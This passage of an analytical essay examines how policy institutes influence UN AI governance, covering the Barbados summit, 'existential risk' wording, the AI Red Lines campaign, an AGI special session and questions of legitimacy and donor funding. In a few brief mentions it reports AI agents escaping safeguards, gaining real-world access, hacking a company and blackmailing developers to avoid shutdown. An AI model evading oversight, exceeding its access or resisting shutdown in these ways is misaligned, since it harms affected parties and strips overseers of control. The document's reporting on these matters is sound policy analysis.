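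Barbados is a harder case. Mottley was already well known for the Bridgetown Initiative, her 2022 plan to reform development finance, and the Call's emphasis on investment fits her government's interests. But the summit's central proposal came from the Secretary-General. The outsider with the most influence over a small state's initiative may therefore be the UN, which usually escapes the suspicion directed at institutes and their donors. Guterres gained a host that could speak for countries without AI companies, and Mottley gained a global audience for a country of fewer than 300,000 people. It would be too simple to call Barbados a vehicle for the UN, since both leaders appear to have got something they wanted.

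Disagreement with the institute would be better evidence of a government's independence than a speech. A government that rejects part of the institute's advice, or asks for something the institute opposes, is clearly using the help for its own ends. After a negotiation, institutes could make such disagreements easier to see by publishing the proposals they gave the host. A researcher could also compare the communiqués of the regional weapons conferences. Identical paragraphs on points that mattered little to the region would suggest that an outsider had supplied them, though some shared wording would be natural because governments copy one another.

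A government's influence also depends on whether it keeps working on the subject after the meeting it hosts. The Marshall Islands has done so on climate change for more than a decade with Independent Diplomat's help. Barbados will have an opportunity to do so at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, when Guterres will no longer be in office to argue for the framework. Its delegation would need people to prepare a draft or to negotiate common terms for buying AI with other Caribbean governments beforehand. The government could hire its own specialists, borrow them from a regional body or accept an institute's offer of help, and the choice will affect how much of the work it controls.

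## Can an institute's own proposal become UN business?

A policy institute needs a government or a UN official to bring its own proposal into the UN. This worked for the idea of a scientific panel on AI, but it often fails. Outsiders have had mixed results with three other proposals: adding "existential risk" to the UN's vocabulary, agreeing international "red lines" for AI, and holding a special session of the General Assembly on artificial general intelligence.

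### From a proposal to a mandate

An outside proposal usually needs four things, in roughly this order:

1. **A sponsor.** A member state can put a draft resolution before the Assembly, and the Secretary-General can put an idea in a report. An institute can do neither.
2. **Wording that governments already accept.** Diplomats like to reuse phrases from earlier resolutions because their capitals have already approved them. A new term leads to questions about what a government would be agreeing to.
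3. **A document that others have to cite.** Delegates soon forget most speeches, but they quote summit agreements and resolutions in later texts for years.
4. **A mandate and money.** A mandate is a task that member states formally give to a UN body or its staff. Staff who have a mandate but no budget must take time from other work.

The order can vary. The Secretary-General signs his own reports, so he can use a new term before any government has agreed to it.

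### "Existential risk" in *Our Common Agenda*

In 2020, governments marked the UN's 75th anniversary by asking António Guterres for recommendations on common problems. A year later, he published his answer, the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021). Its summary begins with COVID-19, conflict and climate change, but the report also discusses "existential risk", "long-termism" and "future generations". finm and ab (2021) pointed this out in a summary for effective altruists a week after its release. The report also proposes institutions to represent future generations and to manage catastrophic risks.

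In its first-year review, the Simon Institute credited some of this language to outsiders. It wrote that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and staff of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute had helped introduce the concepts of existential risk and "intergenerational global public goods" through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. The second term means things like a stable climate that benefit people across borders and generations.

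The Simon Institute worked with these people, and its review doesn't name the officials or say which drafts changed. "Existential" was also familiar at the UN, where island states and Guterres had long used it about climate change. "Long-termism" is better evidence of outside influence, because few people outside Ord's circle used that word in 2021. An official could have taken it from Ord's published work, but is at least as likely to have heard it in conversation. So the outsiders probably affected the report's wording. It is harder to say whether they affected its proposals, because the pandemic had already given governments a reason to prepare for catastrophes.

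Governments then kept the phrase "catastrophic and existential risks" in the negotiated text and slightly strengthened the wording around it. What appears to be an early draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* says that humanity faces "a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks". *The Pact for the Future* (2024), the text put to the Assembly in September 2024, refers to "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make".

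The phrase "existential risk" had therefore entered a document that others cite, but the sentence containing it only describes the state of the world and does not assign or fund any study of such risks. By contrast, the Global Digital Compact, which governments annexed to the same Pact, contained the promise that led to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

The phrase has since spread to other subjects. In September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Inequality does great harm, but it is not obviously an existential risk in the longtermists' sense. The phrase may now cover much of the Secretary-General's agenda, though some people introduced it to set extinction apart from other problems.

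### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, a group of non-profits launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI and its users must never cross, and on how to enforce them. The organisers came from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. CeSIA and The Future Society manage the campaign.

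By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed. They included 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers, among them Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed. Support from both American and Chinese developers is unusual. But the campaign invited only individuals and organisations to sign, so no government is on the list, and former presidents can't put a resolution before the Assembly.

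The organisers built on existing commitments. For example, they pointed out that the United States and China had agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, had adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. They did not endorse any particular red line and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign, because people worried about child safety and people worried about self-replicating AI could support the same text. It also meant that a friendly government had no draft to submit. The landmine campaigners, by contrast, could state their demand in a few words.

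The organisers suggested several routes to an agreement:

| Proposed route | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Willing states promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS groups | More than 30 states signed a separate call that mentions thresholds but not red lines |
| The Scientific Panel publishes a brief on red lines that can be verified | The Panel published a brief on AI agents in September, but its mandate bars it from prescribing policy |
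| The AI summit in India endorses the first red lines in February 2026 | The organisers report a workshop in Delhi but no endorsement |
| The Global Dialogue lists red lines in an outcome document in July 2026 | The Co-Chairs named four areas of convergence, none of them red lines |
| The Assembly or a group of ministers starts treaty talks by the end of 2026 | No talks have started |

The Panel's result is the most surprising, because both co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, had signed the call. Their support could not change the Panel's terms of reference, which member states had written.

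#### How governments responded

The organisers say they engaged with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. They report that the same six risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to children, came up independently at every workshop. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the organisers helped choose the participants and the questions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which came out of one of these meetings, also has chapters on critical infrastructure and human rights, neither of which is among the six.

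The organisers also list US Vice President JD Vance among the political leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his government's position. In September 2026 President Trump told the Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

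The closest governments have come to a positive response is the Finnish and Norwegian call, published that same week. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders asked companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is a weaker version of the red lines the campaign wanted, because crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than break a rule.

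The leaders' text does not mention the campaign. It cites recent cases of AI systems evading test safeguards and gaining access to real-world systems, which would have worried governments even without the campaign. Attendance at the workshops doesn't show much influence either. The organisers say the European Union and seven countries had representatives there. The European Commission, Canada, Denmark and Singapore were among the first to sign the leaders' call, but the other four countries, Brazil, Britain, India and Japan, were not. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Britain, India and Japan among the absent AI powers, along with the United States, China and France.

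Other governments soon began to cite the leaders' call. France had not signed it at first, but the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published seven weeks later, lists it among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. The list does not include the Red Lines campaign. This suggests that governments are quicker to cite a short text signed by prime ministers than one signed by Nobel laureates.

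Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, did adopt the campaign's phrase. On 7 September 2026, he asked governments to agree on red lines and on independent verification of AI safety (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). He said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

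The campaign may have helped with the phrase, but Türk's office had the idea first. In a 2021 report, under his predecessor Michelle Bachelet, it recommended banning AI applications that can't comply with human rights law. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report became an important resource for groups campaigning for red lines.

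#### As the deadline arrives

The campaign is about to miss its deadline. On 24 November 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that countries still needed to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods for evaluating its risks, Xinhua reported. If governments meet the one-year deadline he set in Barbados, they will have a framework about eleven months later than the campaign asked.

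CeSIA and The Future Society had already shifted their emphasis by then. A year after the launch, they and AI Safety Connect published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). It urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) until it can be done safely. It also welcomed the leaders' call and asked all governments to open negotiations on thresholds immediately. This demand is more specific than the original one, though only 22 organisations had signed within the first few days.

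The Red Lines campaign had plenty of support and sensible wording, but it stalled, mainly because no government put a text on red lines before the General Assembly. Its deadline was ambitious but not unreasonable. Governments agreed on the landmine treaty about as quickly once Canada had invited them to sign one, but no government issued such an invitation for red lines.

### A special session on artificial general intelligence

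Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, a non-profit that studies the future, worked through former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, founded in 1992, is made up of these former presidents and has no formal power over the Assembly. The blogger dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, compares it to Britain's House of Lords, although the Lords has more power because it can amend and delay laws.

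The Council convened a panel of experts, led by Glenn, on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Glenn uses the term for systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across a wide range of mental tasks. The panel, whose members included Bengio, released its report on 28 May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). It recommended a special session of the Assembly to discuss four proposals:

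- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments early
- an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency

The Assembly's president had already been asked by letter in March 2025 to convene such a session. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* reports that the letter also included a proposal for a committee of willing states to draft a convention. But the president can't call a special session alone. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes one at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states (97 of 193). One government can start the process by asking the Secretary-General to poll the others, so Glenn's panel needed at least one state willing to do that.

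A year after the report, Glenn still had access to senior people, but apparently no government had backed the special session. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025), a set of slides from November 2025, notes that guests discussed the report at the Council's dinner for Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a presentation from six months later, still listed a request by member states for a special session under "For Discussion". The same list included further letters from the Club of Rome, a group of prominent thinkers on global problems, and a resolution to set up a committee of willing states to study a UN agency.

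The panel published its report at a bad time, a week before the co-facilitators of resolution 79/325 removed two proposed bodies from their draft. Governments that were struggling to agree on one panel and one annual meeting had little reason to take on an observatory, a certification system and possibly an agency as well.

The term "AGI" was another obstacle. People disagree about what counts as AGI, and Glenn himself noted that some think it already exists. Diplomats can more easily agree on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which doesn't commit them to a view of the future. Even the Scientific Panel resisted the subject. In the 2026 slides, Glenn quotes Bengio as saying that the Panel "unfortunately" had no working group on AGI and that its members worried much more about current harms, inequality and human rights. Bengio said resistance to more hypothetical risks came from ordinary academics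 as well as members with ties to industry.

Some of the report's concerns reached the UN anyway, under another name. One of the Scientific Panel's working groups was already looking at misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. In September the Panel published its brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents.

### Does changing the vocabulary matter?

The best argument for working on vocabulary is that officials need agreed language to cite. In 2022 the Simon Institute argued that UN texts give officials shared reference points, which could also make it easier to win support in national capitals for reducing existential risks. A civil servant who wants money to prepare for an extreme pandemic will get a better hearing if her government has already signed a text about "existential risks" than if the idea comes from a philosopher. These gains are real but hard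 to detect, because they are spread over many ministries and many years.

Critics can reply that governments often adopt a phrase instead of acting on it. Türk told the Human Rights Council that everyone acknowledged the need for AI governance, but asked, "where is the action?" The Future of Life Institute, one of the two institutes whose staff the Simon Institute credits with helping to bring "existential risk" into the 2021 report, has made a similar point. When world leaders called for control of AI in September 2026, Anthony Aguirre welcomed their words on the institute's behalf in *Statement* (2026) but said the situation required "practical solutions".

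So far, the critics have the stronger argument on AI. The Security Council held its first meeting on frontier AI two years after governments accepted the Pact's warning about existential risks, but only two months after OpenAI's agents hacked another company. The Simon Institute might reasonably answer that officials who already had a vocabulary for such risks understood the incident faster. Interviews with the diplomats who prepared the meeting could test that.

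The wording that put AI before the Council was also fairly conventional. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This argument made frontier AI a matter of international peace and security, which is the Council's responsibility. Institutes may therefore have more success describing a new danger in terms a UN body already uses than teaching diplomats a new term.

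Critics and supporters also disagree about how much time is left. Island states waited three decades for a loss and damage fund. An institute that expects dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long for a phrase to lead to a programme. It would do better to focus on finding a sponsor.

### The choice of the next Secretary-General

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit in Washington, has tried to influence who that sponsor might be. In an article published on 11 November 2026, Hickok and colleagues at CAIDP argued that the choice of Guterres's successor was critical for AI governance. They wrote that the next Secretary-General's key tasks would include building on the Scientific Panel's first report and on the projects Guterres had announced at the Global Dialogue, such as a pledge on child safety and a fund for AI.

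CAIDP has good reason to care about the post of Secretary-General, because whoever holds it can introduce an idea without first getting consensus, as Guterres did with long-termism in 2021.

However, CAIDP has little power over the choice. The Security Council recommends a candidate, subject to the veto, and the Assembly then makes the appointment. A candidate who promised strong international control of AI would risk an American veto, so they all have a reason to be vague about it. The article also came late, almost seven months after the four candidates began presenting their plans to member states on 21 April, when Guterres had only seven weeks left in office. A question about AI from a friendly government in April would probably have done more, because the candidates would have had to answer it in public.

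CAIDP also says that the recommendations of Guterres's Advisory Body were informed by a five-point plan CAIDP had sent it, which included an international panel on AI. The plan may have done so, but others were proposing similar panels at the time. CAIDP's next good opportunity will probably come early in the new term, when the new Secretary-General chooses senior advisers and decides which of Guterres's AI projects to keep.

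## By what right do institutes take part, and whose interests do they serve?

CAIDP is free to publish its views on the next Secretary-General, but it is harder to explain why diplomats should listen to a non-profit in Washington rather than to anyone else affected by the choice. Legitimacy, the right to take part in shaping public decisions, is different from influence, because an institute could change a resolution without having a good claim to do so.

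### Three grounds of legitimacy

Political scientists commonly judge public decisions by representation (whether citizens take part and governments respond to them), process (how open, inclusive and accountable the decision-making is) and results (whether the policy works). Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, apply these grounds to the European Union and call them input, throughput and output.

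Many scholars think good results can make up for weak representation, or strong representation for poor results. Schmidt and Wood hold that a good process can't make up for a lack of good results or representation, although a bad process can cast doubt on both.

The example of the invented diplomat with ten days to answer a draft shows how the grounds differ. Her government sent her to New York, but nobody sent the institute that briefed her, so the institute can't claim to represent anyone. The process was better because she knew the institute had campaigned for fast reporting. The result should be judged by whether a seven-day deadline serves her country better than a 72-hour one. Schmidt and Wood were writing about bodies that govern. Governments can ignore an adviser, so an adviser should face the same questions but be held to a lower standard.

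### Nobody elected them

In 2000, after protesters had shut down trade talks in Seattle, *The Economist* asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Montanaro treats this rhetorical question as a real problem for democratic theory. She uses the term "self-appointed representatives" for people who claim to speak for others without being elected, such as Martin Luther King or the musician Bono. They can help people whom formal politics overlooks, but without a vote it is hard to know whether those people agree with what the representatives say on their behalf.

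Most policy institutes can avoid this problem by claiming less. An institute does not need a mandate to explain how an incident-reporting deadline would work, but if it tells a meeting what the global South wants, it should be able to say whom it asked.

Institutes usually reply that states keep the vote. Natorski (2025) supports this in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finding that many stakeholders take part in international processes on AI but that states still have the deciding role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out commitments. The talks on resolution 79/325 fit that finding, since governments rejected both Oxford's proposal for a council of states and GPD's call to cover military AI.

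The reply that diplomats have the right to ignore advice is weaker for the smallest missions, because a diplomat who can't judge the advice has no good way of deciding when to ignore it. In the early 2000s, developing countries complained that some NGOs, especially Northern ones, had a stronger voice at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank than many small states did.

Unelected groups can also make governments more equal in negotiations. In *Does the Involvement of Global Civil Society Make International Decision-Making More Democratic?*, Glasius (2006) studied the talks that created the International Criminal Court in 1998. NGOs lent legal experts and interns to small delegations, and a coalition of NGOs set up twelve teams to follow different parts of the text. The coalition also tallied states' positions and found that more than 80% of states wanted a prosecutor who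 could choose cases independently. Without the tally, this support would have gone unrecorded while attention stayed on the most powerful countries. The prosecutor got that power, and leading diplomats admitted that it would not have happened without pressure from NGOs.

Glasius also points out that the court was not a major issue in any national election, so governments had little guidance from their voters, though they had the formal right to decide on it. She still rejects the idea of NGOs as a kind of world parliament. She thinks they should have "a voice not a vote", a phrase she borrows from another writer.

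Erman and Furendal make a similar distinction in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. A "democratic agent" makes decisions for others who have authorised it, directly or through a body they elected. An "agent of democracy" lacks that authority but strengthens values such as transparency and inclusion. The International Committee of the Red Cross has some authority because states gave it tasks under the Geneva Conventions. No AI policy institute has a comparable mandate. Researchers on the Scientific Panel come closest, but the General Assembly appointed them as individuals and gave their employers no mandate.

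Given this objection, an institute cannot claim to represent the public, but it may still deserve to be heard, depending on how it behaves and how good its advice is.

### Donors set the agenda

Free advice comes from the institutes that donors have chosen to support. Montanaro warns that self-appointed representatives may feel more obliged to their donors than to the people they claim to speak for. Five organisations that work on AI at the UN have quite different funders:

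| Organisation | Some of its known support | Emphasis in its work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute | Mostly funders concerned with AI risk, including Open Philanthropy | Frontier AI and the design of UN bodies, with some work on sharing benefits |
| The Future Society | $336,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 | Red lines and serious incidents |
| Center on International Cooperation | Norway, for its agenda paper | Frontier testing, access to computing power, information integrity |
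| DiploFoundation | Set up by Malta and Switzerland; US support for one series | Training for small missions across digital policy |
| Brookings Institution | Many donors, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Analysis of AI summits and US-China rivalry |

The institutes' work matches their funders' concerns most closely in the first two rows of the table, where funders worried about catastrophic risks support institutes that work on frontier AI. The match is looser for Norway, which funded an agenda that covered development as well as safety. One article is too little evidence to judge the match for Brookings. The table lists particular contributions, not whole budgets, and five organisations are too few to establish a pattern.

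Even a close match between the views of donors and institutes would not show that the money had changed anyone's opinions. The Simon Institute's founders, for example, were writing about existential risk before they received their large grants. Donors probably have more effect by deciding which institutes survive. Someone equally able who wanted to advise missions on data centres' water use would need a different foundation, and might not find one.

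Institutes' funding also overlaps more than a diplomat may realise. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund backed the Simon Institute, The Future Society and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative in the same 2025 round. The three have made quite different proposals, which suggests that the fund does not dictate them. But if a mission asks one of them for a second opinion on another's advice, both opinions come from organisations that share a donor.

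Funding for AI projects in poorer countries is also concentrated. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates it at $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. As far as its authors know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. The money helps determine which AI projects a government can afford, and therefore what that government wants from the UN, though most of it does not pay for advice to diplomats.

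An institute's best answer to concerns about donor influence is that its grants are unrestricted, as Brookings says of its donations from companies. Outsiders can't check whether this money affects the findings, but they can ask for examples of work that a major donor disliked. If a long-established institute has none, that is useful to know, though it may simply agree with its donors.

### Most of them are in rich countries

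The organisations that brief diplomats on AI or write proposals for them work mainly from Geneva, New York, London, Oxford, The Hague and Washington, though AI Safety Asia is an exception. *Civil Society and the Legitimation of Global Governance* (Scholte, 2007) described a similar pattern at bodies such as the IMF and the World Trade Organization, where those who spoke for civil society were mostly Western in culture, university-educated and fluent in English.

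The Global Dialogue's written consultation drew on a much wider group. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The two continents have over three-quarters of the world's people, so their share of the suggestions is not surprisingly high, but it is far higher than their share of the institutes that advise missions. People in Nairobi can fill in a form much more easily than they can meet an ambassador in New York.

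Aneja and Gupta work at Digital Futures Lab, a research group in India. They welcome the consultation but object to an assumption they found throughout the Dialogue, that more access to AI is good in itself. In their view, this leaves out who profits when AI spreads and whether it works in development projects at all. They also complain that participants discussed harms without naming the companies and governments responsible. They want formal channels for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities.

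IT for Change, another Indian organisation, and its allies in the Global Digital Justice Forum took a similar view, telling the UN that AI cannot be separated from existing power structures and economic models, according to CADE. They asked the Scientific Panel to study harms to Indigenous peoples and other marginalised groups, and wanted funding rules that would stop donors from shaping the Panel's agenda.

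Where advisers come from can affect what they advise. The African Union's AI strategy, which drew on dozens of experts from across the continent, treats environmental damage and threats to African values as two of its four main kinds of risk. The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems by how dangerous they are. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) links the African emphasis on the environment to pollution from mining in Congo and to oil spills in Nigeria.

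Institutes in rich countries also tend to see a role for their own governments. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from London-based Chatham House, recommends that countries outside the US-China rivalry work together on compatible rules, and describes Britain as well placed to rally them. That may be right, but an institute in Accra would probably have suggested a different country for that role.

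Southern institutes do not necessarily speak for Southern governments. The Group of 77 fought for access to AI applications and computing skills in resolution 79/325, while Aneja and Gupta question whether more access should be the goal. A minister who wants a data centre may therefore agree more with an adviser from Geneva than with one from her own capital. Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* that the global South should be an equal participant and not "diplomatic terrain over which influence is exercised". The South can participate equally even though its governments and researchers disagree.

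Institutes in Geneva and New York can reasonably say that they are there because the negotiators are, and that a diplomat with a question late in the day needs someone nearby, or at least in a similar time zone. Institutes from other regions have the same reason to open an office in those cities, but few can afford one.

### Private advice escapes scrutiny

Critics can point out the flaws in a bad proposal if an institute publishes it, but if the institute raises it privately with an ambassador, nobody else may find out until the wording appears in a draft. This is mainly a problem of process, because other delegations can't respond to an argument they haven't heard, and the public can't tell whose idea a government has adopted.

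The argument for private meetings is that diplomats can't easily admit in an open meeting that they don't understand a term, or test a concession their capital has not approved. Scholte, who helped the IMF write its staff guide on dealing with civil society, accepts that officials sometimes need confidentiality. Disclosing a troop deployment or a change in interest rates too early could defeat its purpose. But Scholte thinks officials exaggerate such reasons to avoid deeper discussion with outsiders. Few conversations about AI capacity-building are as sensitive as a troop deployment.

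Secrecy does not always help the weak, either. In the talks on the International Criminal Court, governments settled the rules on jurisdiction in great secrecy, and the result favoured a few powerful states over the majority. Glasius notes that the sympathetic governments in the room chose not to appeal to public opinion, and lost. At other points in the talks, delegates who believed the public was on their side told NGO newsletters what had happened in closed meetings.

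Much of the conflict disappears if different rules apply to what the diplomat said and to the institute's part in the talks. Her questions and worries can stay private permanently. The institute can still publish the standard version of its briefing, its own position and its funders. It could also name the missions it advised once the talks have ended, when the information is less likely to embarrass them. Some missions would refuse even that, and the institute would then have to decide whether to help them anyway.

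### Neutrality is hard to keep

Institutes that bring rivals together often call themselves neutral. The Simon Institute's event in San Francisco shows how hard it is to be neutral. The announcement, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, calls it neutral and calls for a Scientific Panel supported by both the United States and China. But it also says that "the West" needs export controls and better diplomacy "to keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check", and that explaining American actions more fully would serve the US government's objectives.

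The announcement is undated and lists four hosts but no author. The section on current work, which includes the sentence about the West, refers to the institute as "we", so the institute's staff probably supplied that section, though a host could have written or edited it. The Digital Watch profile, which diplomats are more likely to read, opens in much milder terms.

The difference can be read generously. The announcement's main argument is that Americans should talk more to China, and people near Silicon Valley may be readier to accept that if it comes with a reason they already believe. Mediators routinely tell each side that an agreement would serve its interests. But a Chinese diplomat who read the announcement might reasonably wonder whether the institute was mediating or helping the other side to mediate better. Such an institute would do better to call itself independent and fair,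 and to say nothing about a government that it would not say in front of that government's diplomats.

Formal roles at UN meetings raise the same difficulty. Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI, co-led the first Global Dialogue's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Partnership is a non-profit, but *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as "tech company-led". A few days before the session, Finlay wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that one measure of success would be a shared commitment to building scientific consensus. She wanted the UN to connect existing research efforts, work with the national institutes that test AI models and support open science. She did not ask for binding limits on companies, whereas Aneja and Gupta later called for mandatory disclosure and enforceable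 red lines.

A session leader from Digital Futures Lab might have steered the discussion in a different direction. But Finlay stated her aims and job title publicly, so anyone in the room could take those aims into account, which is more useful than claiming to have none.

Technical advice also involves political choices, even in a two-hour briefing. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that although the Scientific Panel's mandate is "strictly scientific", someone still has to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity, and those decisions depend on what role people think AI should play in society.

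### Donated help may excuse governments from hiring experts

A finance ministry that can get free AI advice from an institute has less reason to pay for a specialist. The government then stays dependent on the institute, and its UN mission loses that help when the institute's grant runs out. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) makes a related point about civil society, which often exposes harms when governments fail to act but "cannot substitute for state accountability".

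Climate talks offer some support for this worry. Island states still use outside lawyers three decades after FIELD first advised them, and the Marshall Islands still works with Independent Diplomat. If the aim was to make outside help unnecessary, it has not yet been met.

That may be the wrong aim for so small a country. It can't employ a specialist for every treaty, and much richer governments hire consultants too. It needs at least one official who knows enough to tell good advice from bad and who will still be there next year. Paying for that post might do more for a government's independence than another course.

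Elsewhere, outside help has not stopped governments from acting for themselves. By July 2025, thirteen African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy, according to Okolo and Raji. That count doesn't show who wrote the documents, and some governments had foreign advisers, but it is evidence against the idea that free advice makes governments passive. Okolo and Raji consider the loss of skilled people to higher-paying companies abroad a bigger obstacle. Institutes can add to this loss and reduce a ministry's capacity if they hire its only AI specialist, even when the job is capacity-building.

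### How institutes compare with company lobbyists

The UN has no public lobbying register like those in Washington and Brussels, so nobody can add up what AI companies spend on influencing delegations. Their access is easier to see. Erman and Furendal note that OpenAI's chief executive advised a US Senate hearing in 2023 and met privately with American lawmakers and several European leaders. OpenAI also lobbied during the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. At the G7 summit in June 2026, according to Finlay, technology executives sat at the table with heads of state. Heads of policy institutes do not regularly receive such invitations.

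Nobody has authorised either companies or institutes to decide for the public, but the two differ in their sources of power. Erman and Furendal distinguish moral authority, which comes from pursuing aims that people widely see as good, from epistemic authority, based on knowledge, and market authority, based on economic weight. AI companies have a great deal of epistemic and market authority. An institute has some knowledge and perhaps some moral standing, but unlike an AI company, it can't offer a country a data centre or threaten to cancel one.

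A company also gains or loses directly from the rules under discussion. Its advice may still be right, and it is often the best source on how its own models work. But a small mission that hears only from companies has no easy way to find out what they left out. Erman and Furendal warn that involving companies could at worst lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

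Institutes can provide a check on companies only if they are independent of them, and some take company money. UN meetings can make the separation between them even less clear. Chatham House says that holding the Global Dialogue alongside the UN's AI for Good summit, which attracts industry, would save money and reach more people, but it wants the UN's digital office to put safeguards in place against undue corporate influence. A policy institute with corporate donors ought to accept similar safeguards.

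### What would help

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and institutes could start without anyone's permission. Members of the Scientific Panel must declare their interests, but an institute that briefs the diplomats negotiating about the Panel has no such duty. It could open each briefing with a page that lists its main funders, their shares of its budget, and its position on the text being negotiated. The UN could also require this of organisations that run sessions at the Global Dialogue. There is a precedent at the World Health Organization, where developing countries led the push for a framework on dealing with NGOs, companies and foundations.

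However, disclosure relies on somebody reading the page. It also leaves the same donors in charge of which institutes exist.

Public money could change that. If governments paid into the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres has proposed, a mission could spend its share on an adviser of its choice, and the adviser would have a reason to please the mission instead of a foundation. The sums need not be large. At the $60,000 that AI Safety Asia requested for a ministerial session and its follow-up, $6 million would pay for a hundred similar projects. That is less than 2% of what donors already spend each year on AI in developing countries, according to the estimate in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*.

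It is difficult to decide who should pay. McNeil warns that a UN-backed AI fund could deepen countries' dependence on big technology firms if those firms contribute money, computing power or training. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls for "sustained, independent funding" for NGOs, including those with developing-country perspectives, but lists "responsible corporate actors" among the funders. If the fund supports advice on how to regulate companies, it would be safer to take no money from them. If that is unrealistic, the fund could at least refuse earmarked gifts and contributions in kind. The Global Digital Justice Forum similarly wanted to keep donors from influencing the Panel's agenda.

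Competing advisers would make it easier to spot a one-sided briefing. The NGO coalition in the criminal court talks was effective partly because it gave officials a single point of contact. The chair said he could not consult every NGO separately. Glasius thinks the arrangement was too comfortable. She wants the UN to seek out opposing views, including those of groups that dislike international institutions. On AI, that would mean hearing from Ryan Nabil, who wants a limited UN role, as well as from those who want red lines.

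A diplomat with ten subjects to cover won't attend three briefings on one paragraph. Two institutes that disagree could instead hold a joint one-hour briefing, where each presents one page of suggested wording and they take questions together. The organisers should first check that they don't have the same main donor.

Institutes based in the regions they serve would probably make the most difference and take the longest to build. Aneja and Gupta want recurring regional meetings with the money and mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities, instead of one-off consultations that feed into Geneva. *Global Index on Responsible AI* suggests subjects on which Southern countries could take shared positions, such as public procurement, labour protections and AI in local languages. A Caribbean institute, for example, could draft common purchasing terms that might give Mottley's kill switch some force.

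Such an institute would face some of the same problems as its counterparts in Geneva. If its money came from the same few foundations, it might have to work on the same subjects. It could also come under pressure from its own government, which a foreign institute can annoy at less risk. Governments in a region could reduce both risks by funding the institute jointly and agreeing in advance that none of them can cut its budget or dismiss its director alone.
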